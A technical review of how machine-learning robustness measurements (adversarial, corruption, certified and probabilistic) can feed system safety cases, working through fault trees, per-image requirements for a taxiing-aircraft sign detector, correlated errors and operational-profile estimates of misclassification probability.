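# Using machine-learning robustness evidence in system safety engineering

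## What safety engineers must show and what robustness tests measure

System safety engineering aims to keep machines such as aircraft, cars and chemical plants from hurting people. Machine-learning robustness research studies the narrower question of whether a trained program, typically a neural network, still gives the right output when something disturbs its input. The two fields began to overlap when engineers started putting neural networks into machines that can kill, for instance to spot pedestrians from a moving car or to read runway signs from a taxiing aircraft.

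The *model* is the trained function alone. The *learned component* is the model together with the pre-processing, post-processing and hardware that run it. The *system* is the whole product, including its sensors, brakes, operators and environment. Robustness tests produce evidence about the model, but a safety engineer must show that the system is safe. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls it misleading to look for safety in the model alone, because redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight lie outside it.

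### The safety engineer's vocabulary

*Harm* is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian without braking. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the premise that no system has zero risk. A system counts as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public must agree on. That level depends on how the system is used, so the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service.

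Engineers express the tolerable risk of a single hazardous event as a *safety target*, the highest acceptable probability of that event given its severity. The customary target for failures that would bring down an airliner is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers use failures per hour for systems that run continuously, such as flight control, and the probability of failure per demand for systems that act only when triggered, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown.

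Severity also sets the *integrity level*, which grades how rigorously a system must be developed. It is called SIL in industry, ASIL in cars and DAL in aviation. On the industrial scale from 1 to 4, the National Academies place traffic lights at SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight control at SIL 4. A higher grade requires more redundancy and testing, and tighter limits on design and operation.

Development traditionally follows the *V-model*. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, analysing hazards, writing requirements for the system and breaking them into requirements for each component. They build at the bottom, then work up the right arm, testing each level against the requirements at the same height on the left. Robustness tests belong low on the right arm and the safety claim at the top. Learned components cause trouble in the steps from those tests to the safety claim.

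One tool for this is the *fault tree*, which starts from the hazardous event and works down to possible causes. OR gates (any one cause is enough) and AND gates (all must occur together) join the causes. In a made-up example, an emergency brake relies on a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The brakes fail on 1 demand in 100,000, and each sensor misses a pedestrian on 1 demand in 100. The car fails to stop if the brakes fail or if both sensors miss. If the misses are independent, the engineer multiplies through the AND gate and, since the numbers are small, adds through the OR gate. This gives 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.00001 = 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,000. If dense fog also blinds both sensors on 1 demand in 1,000, the total becomes about ten times higher. The fog causes a *common-cause failure*, in which one condition makes several supposedly independent safeguards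 fail together.

All this goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The stated use includes the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. A reviewer looks for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, such as the fog described above.

### Random failures, systematic failures and trained models

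Engineers need failure rates for the lowest-level events in a fault tree, and they have them for hardware. Relays wear out, solder cracks, and stray particles flip bits in memory. These *random hardware failures* occur at different times in identical parts, so engineers can count them over a large fleet, compute a rate, and lower the risk by fitting a second part.

A software bug, by contrast, is in the code from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Every copy of the program has the same bug, so adding a second copy does not protect against such *systematic failures*. Testing also cannot practically show that their rate meets the strictest targets. To be 95 percent confident that a failure rate lies below 10⁻⁹ per hour, a team needs about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years on one test rig.

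Safety standards therefore take a different approach to software. They call for a rigorous development process, with written requirements, code traced to those requirements, reviews, measured test coverage and independent checkers. The rigour required increases with the integrity level. Nobody has a formula for converting a number of code reviews into failures per hour. The argument is only that careful work leaves few faults, and the main evidence for it is decades of airline flights using such software.

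A trained model's faults seem to be systematic. Its weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same image produces the same output each time, and two copies make the same mistakes. It also does not wear out. But the remedies for systematic faults assume a specification to check against and a line of code to repair, and a neural network has neither in the usual sense. As the National Academies observe, its only specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image. Training minimises an average error and rarely brings it to zero. When a tester finds a misread image, the team has no faulty line to correct, so it retrains the model and may well find errors on other images instead.

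Engineers therefore describe the model's errors statistically, even if the model is deterministic, because the images it receives vary randomly. The error rate depends on both the model and its *operational profile*, the probability distribution of inputs the system meets in use. The same car can have a different error rate in a foggier city, even if the model's weights stay the same.

That also holds for ordinary software, and the operational profile is itself an idea from software reliability engineering, but the difference in degree is very large. A team that removes a bug from flight software hopes that almost none remain, while a team that trains a vision model expects an error rate of a few percent and has to plan around it. The National Academies conclude that the established safeguards against systematic failures do not generally fit a technology without a written specification. Some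 safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

### What the robustness tests measure

Most robustness research starts from *local robustness*. Let f be the model, x an input such as a photograph, and ε a small distance. The model is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This means that no input within distance ε of x changes the output. Distance often means the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), so ε = 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An input within that range that changes the output is an *adversarial example*. Such inputs exist because an image has so many pixels that changes too faint to see can add up to a large change. In a well-known demonstration, a network classifies a slightly altered image of a school bus as an ostrich.

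The formula does not include the correct label, so a model that gives every image the same label satisfies it. Benchmarks therefore report *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both before and during an attack. The formula also covers only images within ε of x, and a fogged lens or a tilted camera usually moves an image much further than that.

A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper limit on the true figure. *Certified robustness* instead relies on a proof, which applies only to images within ε. The leading tools start with the range of values each pixel may have and calculate, layer by layer, guaranteed limits on the network's output scores. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst combination those limits allow, the property holds for every image in the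 range. If the limits are too loose to decide, the tool splits the problem into cases, such as a given neuron being active or inactive, and tries again.

Tests of robustness to *natural corruption* involve no attacker. Testers add fog, blur, noise or compression damage to a standard set of images, at several levels of severity, and average the accuracy. This average does not account for how often each condition occurs in use, so fog has the same weight whether the system encounters it daily or once in ten years. It also omits any condition the testers did not include.

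One kind of robustness does not guarantee another. In *RobustBench*, a public benchmark and library of models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added the heaviest grade of synthetic fog to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary model still classified 74.4 percent of them correctly, while three models hardened against attacks classified 38.8, 31.1 and 22.0 percent correctly. Such hardening does improve accuracy averaged over all corruptions, but an engineer whose operational design domain includes fog cannot rely on that average.

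*Distribution shift* is the wider problem of a mismatch between a system's training data and the inputs it receives in use. The National Academies trace it to three possible causes: the training data missed part of the operational design domain, the data came from a simulator, or cases that were rare in training became common in use, as when a hospital for military veterans adopts an imaging model trained at a university hospital. A model may also have learned to rely on a coincidence in its training data, like the one that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A test on shifted data measures performance only under the shifts that the testers thought of.

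*Probabilistic robustness* replaces "every" in the first formula with a probability:

PR(x, ε) = Pr[f(x′) = f(x)], where x′ is a random disturbance of x within distance ε.

A model with one adversarial example among a billion harmless neighbours fails the first test but gets a nearly perfect score on this one. Zhao also describes a version for the whole model, which averages PR over inputs x drawn from the operational profile. This is the closest that robustness research comes to the terms safety engineers use, but it leaves a lot out. Someone still has to justify the distribution of disturbances. A changed label does not necessarily cause harm, since a car that mistakes a van for a truck still brakes. The formula also treats each image separately, whereas a car processes a stream of them, in which ten misses in a row are far worse than ten scattered over an hour.

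Zhao argues that worst-case robustness matters mainly for security, where an attacker is looking for weak spots, and that for safety, keeping the proportion of failures under a threshold is enough. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, seems to disagree. In remarks reported in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), he described average-case accuracy as the concern of machine-learning researchers and worst-case accuracy as that of safety engineers. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. A safety target is a probability, so it allows for rare failures, but an average over all driving can look acceptable even if failures are concentrated at dusk near pedestrian crossings. The National Academies would have engineers set and check accuracy separately for each scenario, with tighter limits where the harm would be worse.

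### Where the scores stand

In 2025 the National Academies noted that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 percent on RobustBench, which tests models against a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. The top score has barely changed since. The table lists the best RobustBench scores alongside certified results from the 2026 round of an annual contest for verification tools, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger ones.

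| Test | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Accuracy under the test | Ordinary model under the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100, attack, ε = 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | – |
| ImageNet, attack, ε = 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 96.56% | 92.78% | 73.46% |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 81.38% | 67.55% | 39.48% |
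| CIFAR-10, certified, ε = 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | – |
| CIFAR-10, certified, ε = 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | – |

The newest models in the RobustBench tables date from 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 attack-hardened models on the leaderboard in July 2026 and found none from after 2024 on CIFAR-10. Bunzel reports 75.28 percent robust accuracy for one of the models, while RobustBench lists 73.10 percent, probably because RobustBench uses the lowest result from any attack and Bunzel used the AutoAttack result.

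Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. On undisturbed images, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 percentage points on average, and on ImageNet the difference is 13.06 points. Differences in architecture explain part of this gap, but some of it remains when Bunzel compares comparable models. The loss may be acceptable when defending against a determined attacker, but in a safety argument it can mean more errors on the ordinary images that make up most of the operational profile.

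The results of the 2026 verification contest look better, but people who propose contest problems tend to choose ones that are within reach. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. A two-person team built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so good verifiers may be getting easier to build. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, a type of network common in current perception work, had only 68,000 to 76,000, because the proposers had cut down the layers to make them tractable. For the object detector, they replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. One set of problems covers camera movement, which a safety engineer would want to test, but the movement is only about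 a hundredth of a millimetre.

The verifiers are also software and have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-place tool and one from the winning tool. The National Academies had judged that verification was orders of magnitude behind the perception models in use, and this still seems true for transformers and object detectors.

### From a percentage to one in a billion

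Frueh quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹". The committee's report says that a 5 percent error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, and that the gap between that rate and what safety-critical systems need is essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

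The comparison is rough because the units differ: 5 percent is a share of images, while the airliner's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per hour. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a model with 5 percent error gets 1,800 of them wrong. Counted per hour, the gap is far wider than Pappas's numbers suggest. Yet most of those errors would hurt nobody, because the object is far away, the model labels the next image correctly, or the lidar has also detected the object. A score for the model alone cannot establish how wide the gap is, since it doesn't measure what happens between a wrong label and a collision. The rest of the system has to close much of the gap, for example with a second sensor or a *runtime monitor*, a separate function that checks the component during use and triggers a safe response when the output appears unreliable.

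Engineers have few established ways of measuring how well the rest of the system does that work. The National Academies distinguish learner-centric evaluation, which judges a model, from application-centric evaluation, which judges the integrated system where it will be used. Model evaluation mostly consists of *open-loop tests*, in which the model processes recorded or generated inputs and its outputs affect nothing. A system also needs *closed-loop tests*, in which the outputs control the machine and so change the inputs it receives next. The committee calls application-centric evaluation "largely a green field". In Research Gap 9, it calls for methods that cover a system's behaviour in expected, slightly abnormal and wholly unforeseen conditions, from development through to operation. In Research Gap 10, it adds that general performance scores are not usually enough to evaluate safety,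 and asks for measures tied to particular scenarios and tasks.

Zhao, writing from the robustness side, reaches a similar conclusion. A few studies have tried to use probabilistic robustness to support claims about whole systems, but there is still no rigorous method for doing this, and end-to-end case studies are also missing. One open question is empirical: whether evidence about a model supports a claim about the system around it, so that a better robustness score means fewer people hurt, and how many fewer. The other is institutional: how standards written for parts that wear out and code written to a specification can accommodate such evidence.

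## From a system safety target to a requirement on the model

On the left arm of the V-model, engineers turn a limit on harm into limits on individual parts. The limit for a relay is a failure rate, but for a neural network it has to be something a machine-learning team can measure, such as the share of images in which the network misses an object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through one such derivation in full for a braking aid that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft is heading for an area it must not enter.

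### From the hazard to the component

A neural network checks images from a forward-facing camera for no-entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when enough images show one. Pai adapted the design from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. The original system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out, so the main protection is still the pilots, who are supposed to see the sign themselves. The alert matters only if they are distracted.

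For that reason the hazard analysis rates a failed alert as minor, meaning a slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew. Aviation guidance allows such a failure once in 1,000 flight hours. The rating depends on the role, not the network. In *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, Schumann gave a runway-sign classifier the second-lowest of five aviation assurance levels if it aided the pilot, and one of the top two if it acted autonomously.

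A fault tree then divides the allowance among three causes of a failed alert: the aircraft's warning system malfunctions, other hardware breaks, or the learned component does not report the sign. Dmitriev and colleagues had allotted 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to unreported signs, which they halved to 2×10⁻⁴ because they assumed two no-entry signs on an average flight. Pai keeps this number and calls it a limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes it a limit per sign, so the component may fail to report at most one sign in 5,000.

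Aviation engineers normally enter only hardware failures in a fault tree, but Pai includes a network's errors as well. He justifies this on the grounds that images arrive at random, so the wrong answers have a long-run frequency. He also corrects the original tree, which equated a missing alert with a loss of the alerting function. An alert can fail to sound even when all the equipment is working, and this is the main concern with a learned component.

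To simplify the derivation, Pai assumes that the camera works and records the scene accurately, that nothing corrupts the images on their way to the network, and that no other object in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. These assumptions exclude much of what robustness tests cover, such as dirty lenses and tampered images.

### From the component to the single image

The network has to detect the sign while the aircraft can still stop. Its range is at most 85 metres, the aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 m/s². At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection, during which the component processes twelve images. It confirms a sign if the network detects one in any six or more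 of them.

The component therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent of each other, their number follows a binomial distribution:

P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12.

Here m is the number of misses, and C(12, m) counts the ways m misses can be distributed among the twelve images. For p = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7×10⁻⁵. The other five terms bring the total to 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the 2×10⁻⁴ that the target allows. The total reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124, the highest miss rate the component can tolerate. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. In the machine-learning team's terms, the network needs a *recall* (the share of real signs it detects) of at least 90 percent.

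Pai's limit on p depends heavily on the confirmation rule. It rises to about 0.177 if five detections are enough and falls to about 0.087 if seven are required. With a laxer rule, a worse network can meet the target, but more false alarms get through. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and concedes that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, and got a rule of five detections and a miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination gives a failure probability of about 4×10⁻⁴, twice the target.

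The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. With the same twelve images and the same rule, a network that missed 2 percent of images would fail to confirm fewer than one sign in a billion. A miss rate that any good vision model might reach would therefore produce the kind of failure rate that aviation requires for catastrophic failures. This happens because the formula raises a small number to the seventh power, which is valid only if the network's misses are independent from one image to the next.

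Pai also works out how many test samples the requirement calls for. He identifies the miss rate with the *generalisation error* of learning theory, which is the average error over all the inputs the network would meet in use. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, that average is the failure probability he needs for the fault tree. Nobody can observe it directly, so a team has to estimate it from a test. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be:

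Pr(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ηε²),

where η is the number of independent samples and ε the tolerance. Pai takes half the distance between 0.124 and 0.1 as his tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the error is larger. Solving for η gives ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), which comes to 26,393 samples. Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number. The inequality holds for any distribution of images, which makes it pessimistic. Pai points out that other methods, such as a normal approximation, could give smaller numbers, and with his settings that approximation needs about 6,800.

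### When images fail together

Twelve images from 1.2 seconds of taxiing show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. As Pai acknowledges, if low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Because the images are correlated and the network has no memory or randomness of its own, its answers are also correlated, which violates the independence condition.

Suppose the network misses the sign in every image on 1 percent of approaches and, on the rest, misses it in 9.1 percent of images, independently. Its average miss rate is still 0.1, so it meets the requirement. But it fails to confirm the sign on just over 1 percent of approaches, about 50 times the target. In the extreme case, where it detects the sign in either every image of an approach or none, it fails on 10 percent of approaches, 500 times the target.

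Much rarer blackouts are enough to break the target. Independent misses at a rate of 0.1 use 5×10⁻⁵ of the network's 2×10⁻⁴ allowance. Losing the sign completely on one approach in about 6,700 would use the remaining 1.5×10⁻⁴. Blackouts that rare would raise the average miss rate only from 0.1 to 0.10014, which a test with a tolerance of 0.012 could not detect.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes independent samples, and twelve images of one approach may provide little more information than one image. At twelve images per approach, a team could collect 26,393 images by filming about 2,200 approaches, but if each approach counts as only one sample, it needs to film 26,393 approaches.

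How strongly real detectors' errors cluster has to be measured, and the evidence is patchy. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call learned detectors' results at neighbouring moments "highly correlated". In one of their recordings, a laser-based detector misses a distant car for three steps in a row, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5 percent would lower its estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9 percent to 11 percent. Software that allowed for lasting misses would still put it at 87.5 percent. Yet when they built such allowances into a tracker, its accuracy score rose only from 86.4 to 86.6 with their best detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a weaker one. They suspect that the better detector had few unexplained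 misses left, since the tracker already accounted for cars hidden behind other objects.

Long runs of misses do occur, though. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a scene from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which a detector misses the car directly ahead for 38 frames. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all frames would miss 38 in a row only once in about 275 billion tries. Avoiding the car by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared, but a gentle lane change would also have avoided it, so the run was not necessarily dangerous.

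The same difficulty appears in work on cars. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) derived the probability that a car using lidar crashes when approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash. They therefore calculated the probability that a detector misses at least 14 frames in an approach of at most 55, also using a binomial formula. A later study, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), reused the rule of nine frames plus five.

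Salay and colleagues' detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary test frames and 4.5 percent of frames from crowded scenes. Allowing for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7 and 11.0 percent, the second by more because only 67 frames showed crowded scenes. The final bound is about one hazardous pattern of misses in 10,000 approaches. Nearly nine tenths of it comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better there in tests. Most of the calculated risk therefore comes from a shortage of data, and more testing could reduce it.

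Salay and colleagues accept that a detector's misses are independent for typical cars but concede that they are not for unusual ones, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. They propose separate formulas for the two kinds. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, the chance of a hazardous pattern would be ten times their bound.

### Whether a false assumption can yield a valid requirement

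Pai replies that his binomial model is for specifying requirements, not verifying them. A team must test the component against all of his requirements on real, correlated sequences of images. The top requirement is still that the component fails to report fewer than one sign in 5,000. A network that fails throughout whole approaches to signs would not pass that test, however good its average performance, so the reply works in this respect.

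He also argues that the per-image figures meet the target "by construction". In his view they mark the worst behaviour the system can tolerate, because random errors lie somewhere between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. This argument fails because the construction relies on errors being independent. The network with blackouts on 1 percent of approaches satisfies the per-image limit but misses the target by a factor of fifty. For a given average error rate, bunched errors are much worse than random ones.

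The per-image limit isn't necessary for safety either. A network might always miss the sign in the first four images, when the sign is farthest away, and always find it in the other eight. Its miss rate would be 33 percent, but it would never fail to confirm a sign. This network would fail a per-image limit of 0.1, while the one with blackouts would pass.

So the figure of 0.1 is useful mainly as a rough design target for the network early in development, before the team has filmed thousands of approaches. The evidence for the safety claim has to come from whole approaches. About 15,000 approaches without an unreported sign would support the safety target directly at 95 percent confidence, with no formula for combining images. Pai asks for a similar order of magnitude of independent samples to check the per-image rate.

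Another option is to write the requirement for a sequence of frames. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the rule that a car must stop if someone is crossing. It derives the requirements that the detector find pedestrians from 50 metres away, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and miss each person in at most one frame in five. If that last limit applies to every short sequence, it rules out long runs of misses, whatever the average. But the limit is a judgement based on the car's limited computing power and the fact that later software ignores changes in single frames. It is not derived from a failure probability.

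### The York lane-centering study

A University of York group that includes some of the same people has since attached probabilities to such a chain. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider a car that keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker uses them to work out the car's position, and a controller steers. The table shows how the requirements on the system lead to requirements on the network.

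| Level | Requirement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area | Fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour |
| Perception | The position error does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row | Fails 4.7×10⁻⁹ times per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for too long | 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy (share of frames classified correctly) | At least 0.889 |
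| Network | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Network | Precision (share of reported markings that are real) | Above 0.995 |
| Network | Mean squared error of detected positions | Below 0.66 m |

The 0.66-metre figure follows from the widths of the car and the lane. The team adds a layer of requirements on the learned component, between those on perception and those on the network. Each requirement has a fixed form that states the context, the quantity to measure, its limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, and the permitted probability of failure. Engineers' usual sentence templates don't include the last two. The team also references the paragraph that justifies each number in the chain, so a reviewer can find where judgement has replaced calculation.

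The step from perception to accuracy is one of those places. The team wants a run of 143 bad frames to be less likely than 6×10⁻¹⁰. It assumes that errors are not independent and that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame in the run. From this it calculates that the error rate per frame may be at most 0.027. Setting the product of the 143 growing probabilities equal to the target does give a starting rate of 0.027, but from about the 76th frame the calculation uses probabilities greater than 1, which are impossible.

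Under other assumptions about persistence, the permitted error rate varies by nine orders of magnitude. If errors were independent between frames, the network could be wrong in 86 percent of frames and still meet the limit on runs. If the first error always led to 142 more, the permitted rate would be 6×10⁻¹⁰. Shahbeigi and colleagues offer no measurement that supports a growth factor of 1.05 over any other value.

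An error rate of 0.027 calls for an accuracy of 0.973, but the requirement is only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. The paper attributes the difference to protective measures elsewhere in the architecture and to results from offline validation, but gives no calculation. The recall and precision limits still rest on the stricter 0.027, along with a second figure that allows the network to report no marking in up to 79.8 percent of frames. This second figure does seem to assume independence between frames, since 0.798 to the power of 94 is about 6×10⁻¹⁰, and 94 frames is the longest gap the tracker may bridge.

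The last row of the table contains a smaller mistake. The mean squared error is in square metres, so a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows.

Shahbeigi and colleagues write that developers must eliminate systematic failures and cannot use probabilities to excuse them. Any reproducible failure during validation means repeating the safety process. This is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.889, because every error in the permitted 11 percent is a reproducible failure.

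### Where robustness enters the budget

Pai's derivation has no separate term for robustness so far. He argues that from a safety standpoint a miss is a miss, whether the image was clean or disturbed. If a network breaks down under disturbance, somebody has failed to describe the operational design domain and its distribution of inputs properly, much as aviation treats fragile conventional software as a sign of inadequate requirements. He therefore proposes to keep one error budget and split it:

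R = R⁽ʳ⁾ + R⁽ᵍ⁾,

where R is the total permitted error rate of 0.124, R⁽ʳ⁾ the part due to a lack of robustness, and R⁽ᵍ⁾ the part due to ordinary errors on unfamiliar images. He leaves it to future work to say how a team should measure R⁽ʳ⁾, and suggests that the frequency of abnormal inputs that lead to failures might serve.

Measurements of the kind needed to fill in R⁽ʳ⁾ exist. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe a process for collecting difficult test data. A team picks a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather and scenery the test images cover, and notes which kind of defect it can reveal. If the data fall short of a target value, the team adds images. It then checks whether the network does worse on the new images, as it should if they are good test data, and repeats the cycle with another measure.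 The process requires target values already derived from the system's safety requirements, and it doesn't include a method for deriving them.

Sahu and Carlan tried it on two networks, using artificially altered images instead of newly collected ones. A network for recognising stop signs missed 3.33 percent of them in the original images and 32.6 percent after synthetic snow was added. It missed 98.33 percent in images built to trigger unusual combinations of activity inside the network, though such images may never occur on a road. For a network that marks railway tracks in images, they measured how much its output overlapped with the correct regions. The overlap fell from 57.68 to 43.87 percent in synthetic fog, and to below 5 percent with random pixel noise.

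Suppose a detector with the stop-sign miss rates works under Pai's rule of six detections in twelve images, and one approach in twenty takes place in snow. Snow contributes 1.6 percentage points to the average miss rate and clear weather 3.2, totaling 4.8 percent, less than half of the permitted 10 percent. But about 6 percent of the snowy approaches end without a confirmed sign, even if the misses within each approach are independent. Over all approaches, the failure probability is about 0.3 percent, 15 times the target. The two parts of the error rate add up as Pai's formula says, but the total can stay within the limit while the system misses its target, because the snowy images occur together in the same approaches.

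A budget for each condition would expose it. Shahbeigi and colleagues similarly define robustness as meeting the same performance requirements in every part of the operational design domain. They start a list with one simple set of conditions, such as a sunny motorway, then vary one attribute at a time and add each new set until the list covers everything that could affect the network. Under that definition, a miss rate of 32.6 percent in snow violates the requirement, however rare snow may be. Safety experts and machine-learning engineers have to decide together which attributes matter and record the ones they leave out.

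That decision can be wrong even when measured test coverage is high. Before Sahu and Carlan added fog to their railway images, they measured how well the test set covered its operational design domain by counting the pairs of labels that occurred together. The set contained 712 of 714 possible pairs, a coverage of 99.71 percent. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage figure did not account for fog.

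## From robustness measurements to a probability of failure

A team that already has a trained network can work in the opposite direction from Pai by estimating how often the network will be wrong in use, entering that number in the fault tree, and checking whether the system meets its target. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), describes a way to do this with robustness measurements. They believe their method was the first to combine such measurements with an operational profile. It estimates the *probability of misclassification per random input* (pmi), the chance that the model gets the next input wrong.

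### Adding up small cells

The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i, the engineer needs two numbers: Opᵢ, the share of operation that falls in the cell, and λᵢ, the chance that the model misclassifies a random input from it. The pmi, λ, is then

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ, summed over all cells.

Suppose images of a sign differ only in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an engineer divides the scale into four cells.

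| Brightness | Share of operation | Chance of error in the cell | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00080 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00200 |

The products add up to 0.00312, or one error in about 320 images. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the darkest cell, which makes up 1 percent of operation. A plain average of the four error rates would give 0.055, about eighteen times too high, because it weights darkness and daylight equally. If the system moves to a place where the darkest cell makes up 3 percent of operation and the brightest 68 percent, the pmi rises to 0.0071.

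With real images, the first step is to choose the cell size. The correct label must be the same throughout a cell, or errors there can't be defined. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in standard image datasets, images from different classes are always at least some distance 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times larger than the disturbances in robustness tests. They measure r in the data they have and make the cells slightly smaller.

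To estimate the share of operation, they use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump of probability on each recorded input and adds up the humps. To estimate the chance of error, they run the model on random points from the cell and count the mistakes. This is the same as measuring probabilistic robustness, except that they compare the model's output with the correct label instead of with its output on the undisturbed image. They count only the frame in which an object first appears, because the formula treats inputs as independent.

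### Why a worst-case result gives no probability

A worst-case test shows only whether a cell contains an error. In the brightness example, all four cells do, so the engineer can conclude only that each λᵢ is between 0 and 1, and the upper limit on the pmi is 1. If the team retrains the model until a verifier can prove that the brightest cell contains no errors, the limit falls to 0.30, which is still about a hundred times the true rate.

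Dong and colleagues compared formal verification with probabilistic estimates on four models, around one chosen image for each. Two models read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One model in each pair had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images to make a model more robust. A verification tool could not prove robustness in any of the four cases. The estimated error rate was 42 percent for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and between 6×10⁻¹⁹ and 2×10⁻²² for the other three. Verification therefore gave the same result for models whose estimated error rates differed by up to 21 orders of magnitude.

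Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁹ tries to find a single error at such rates. The estimator instead works in rounds. It measures how close each disturbed image comes to being misclassified, keeps the closest tenth, draws new samples near those, and repeats until it reaches actual errors. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the probability, so nineteen rounds of one tenth give 10⁻¹⁹. But the result depends on the assumption that noise is uniform within the cell, and no camera is known to match that assumption closely enough to support a probability this small.

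A proof that covers only part of a cell limits errors to the rest of the cell, but this helps very little for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a proof that reaches 99 percent of the way to the cell's edge in each of them covers only about 4×10⁻¹⁴ of the cell's volume. Under the uniform-noise assumption, this is also the probability that an input falls in the part the proof covers.

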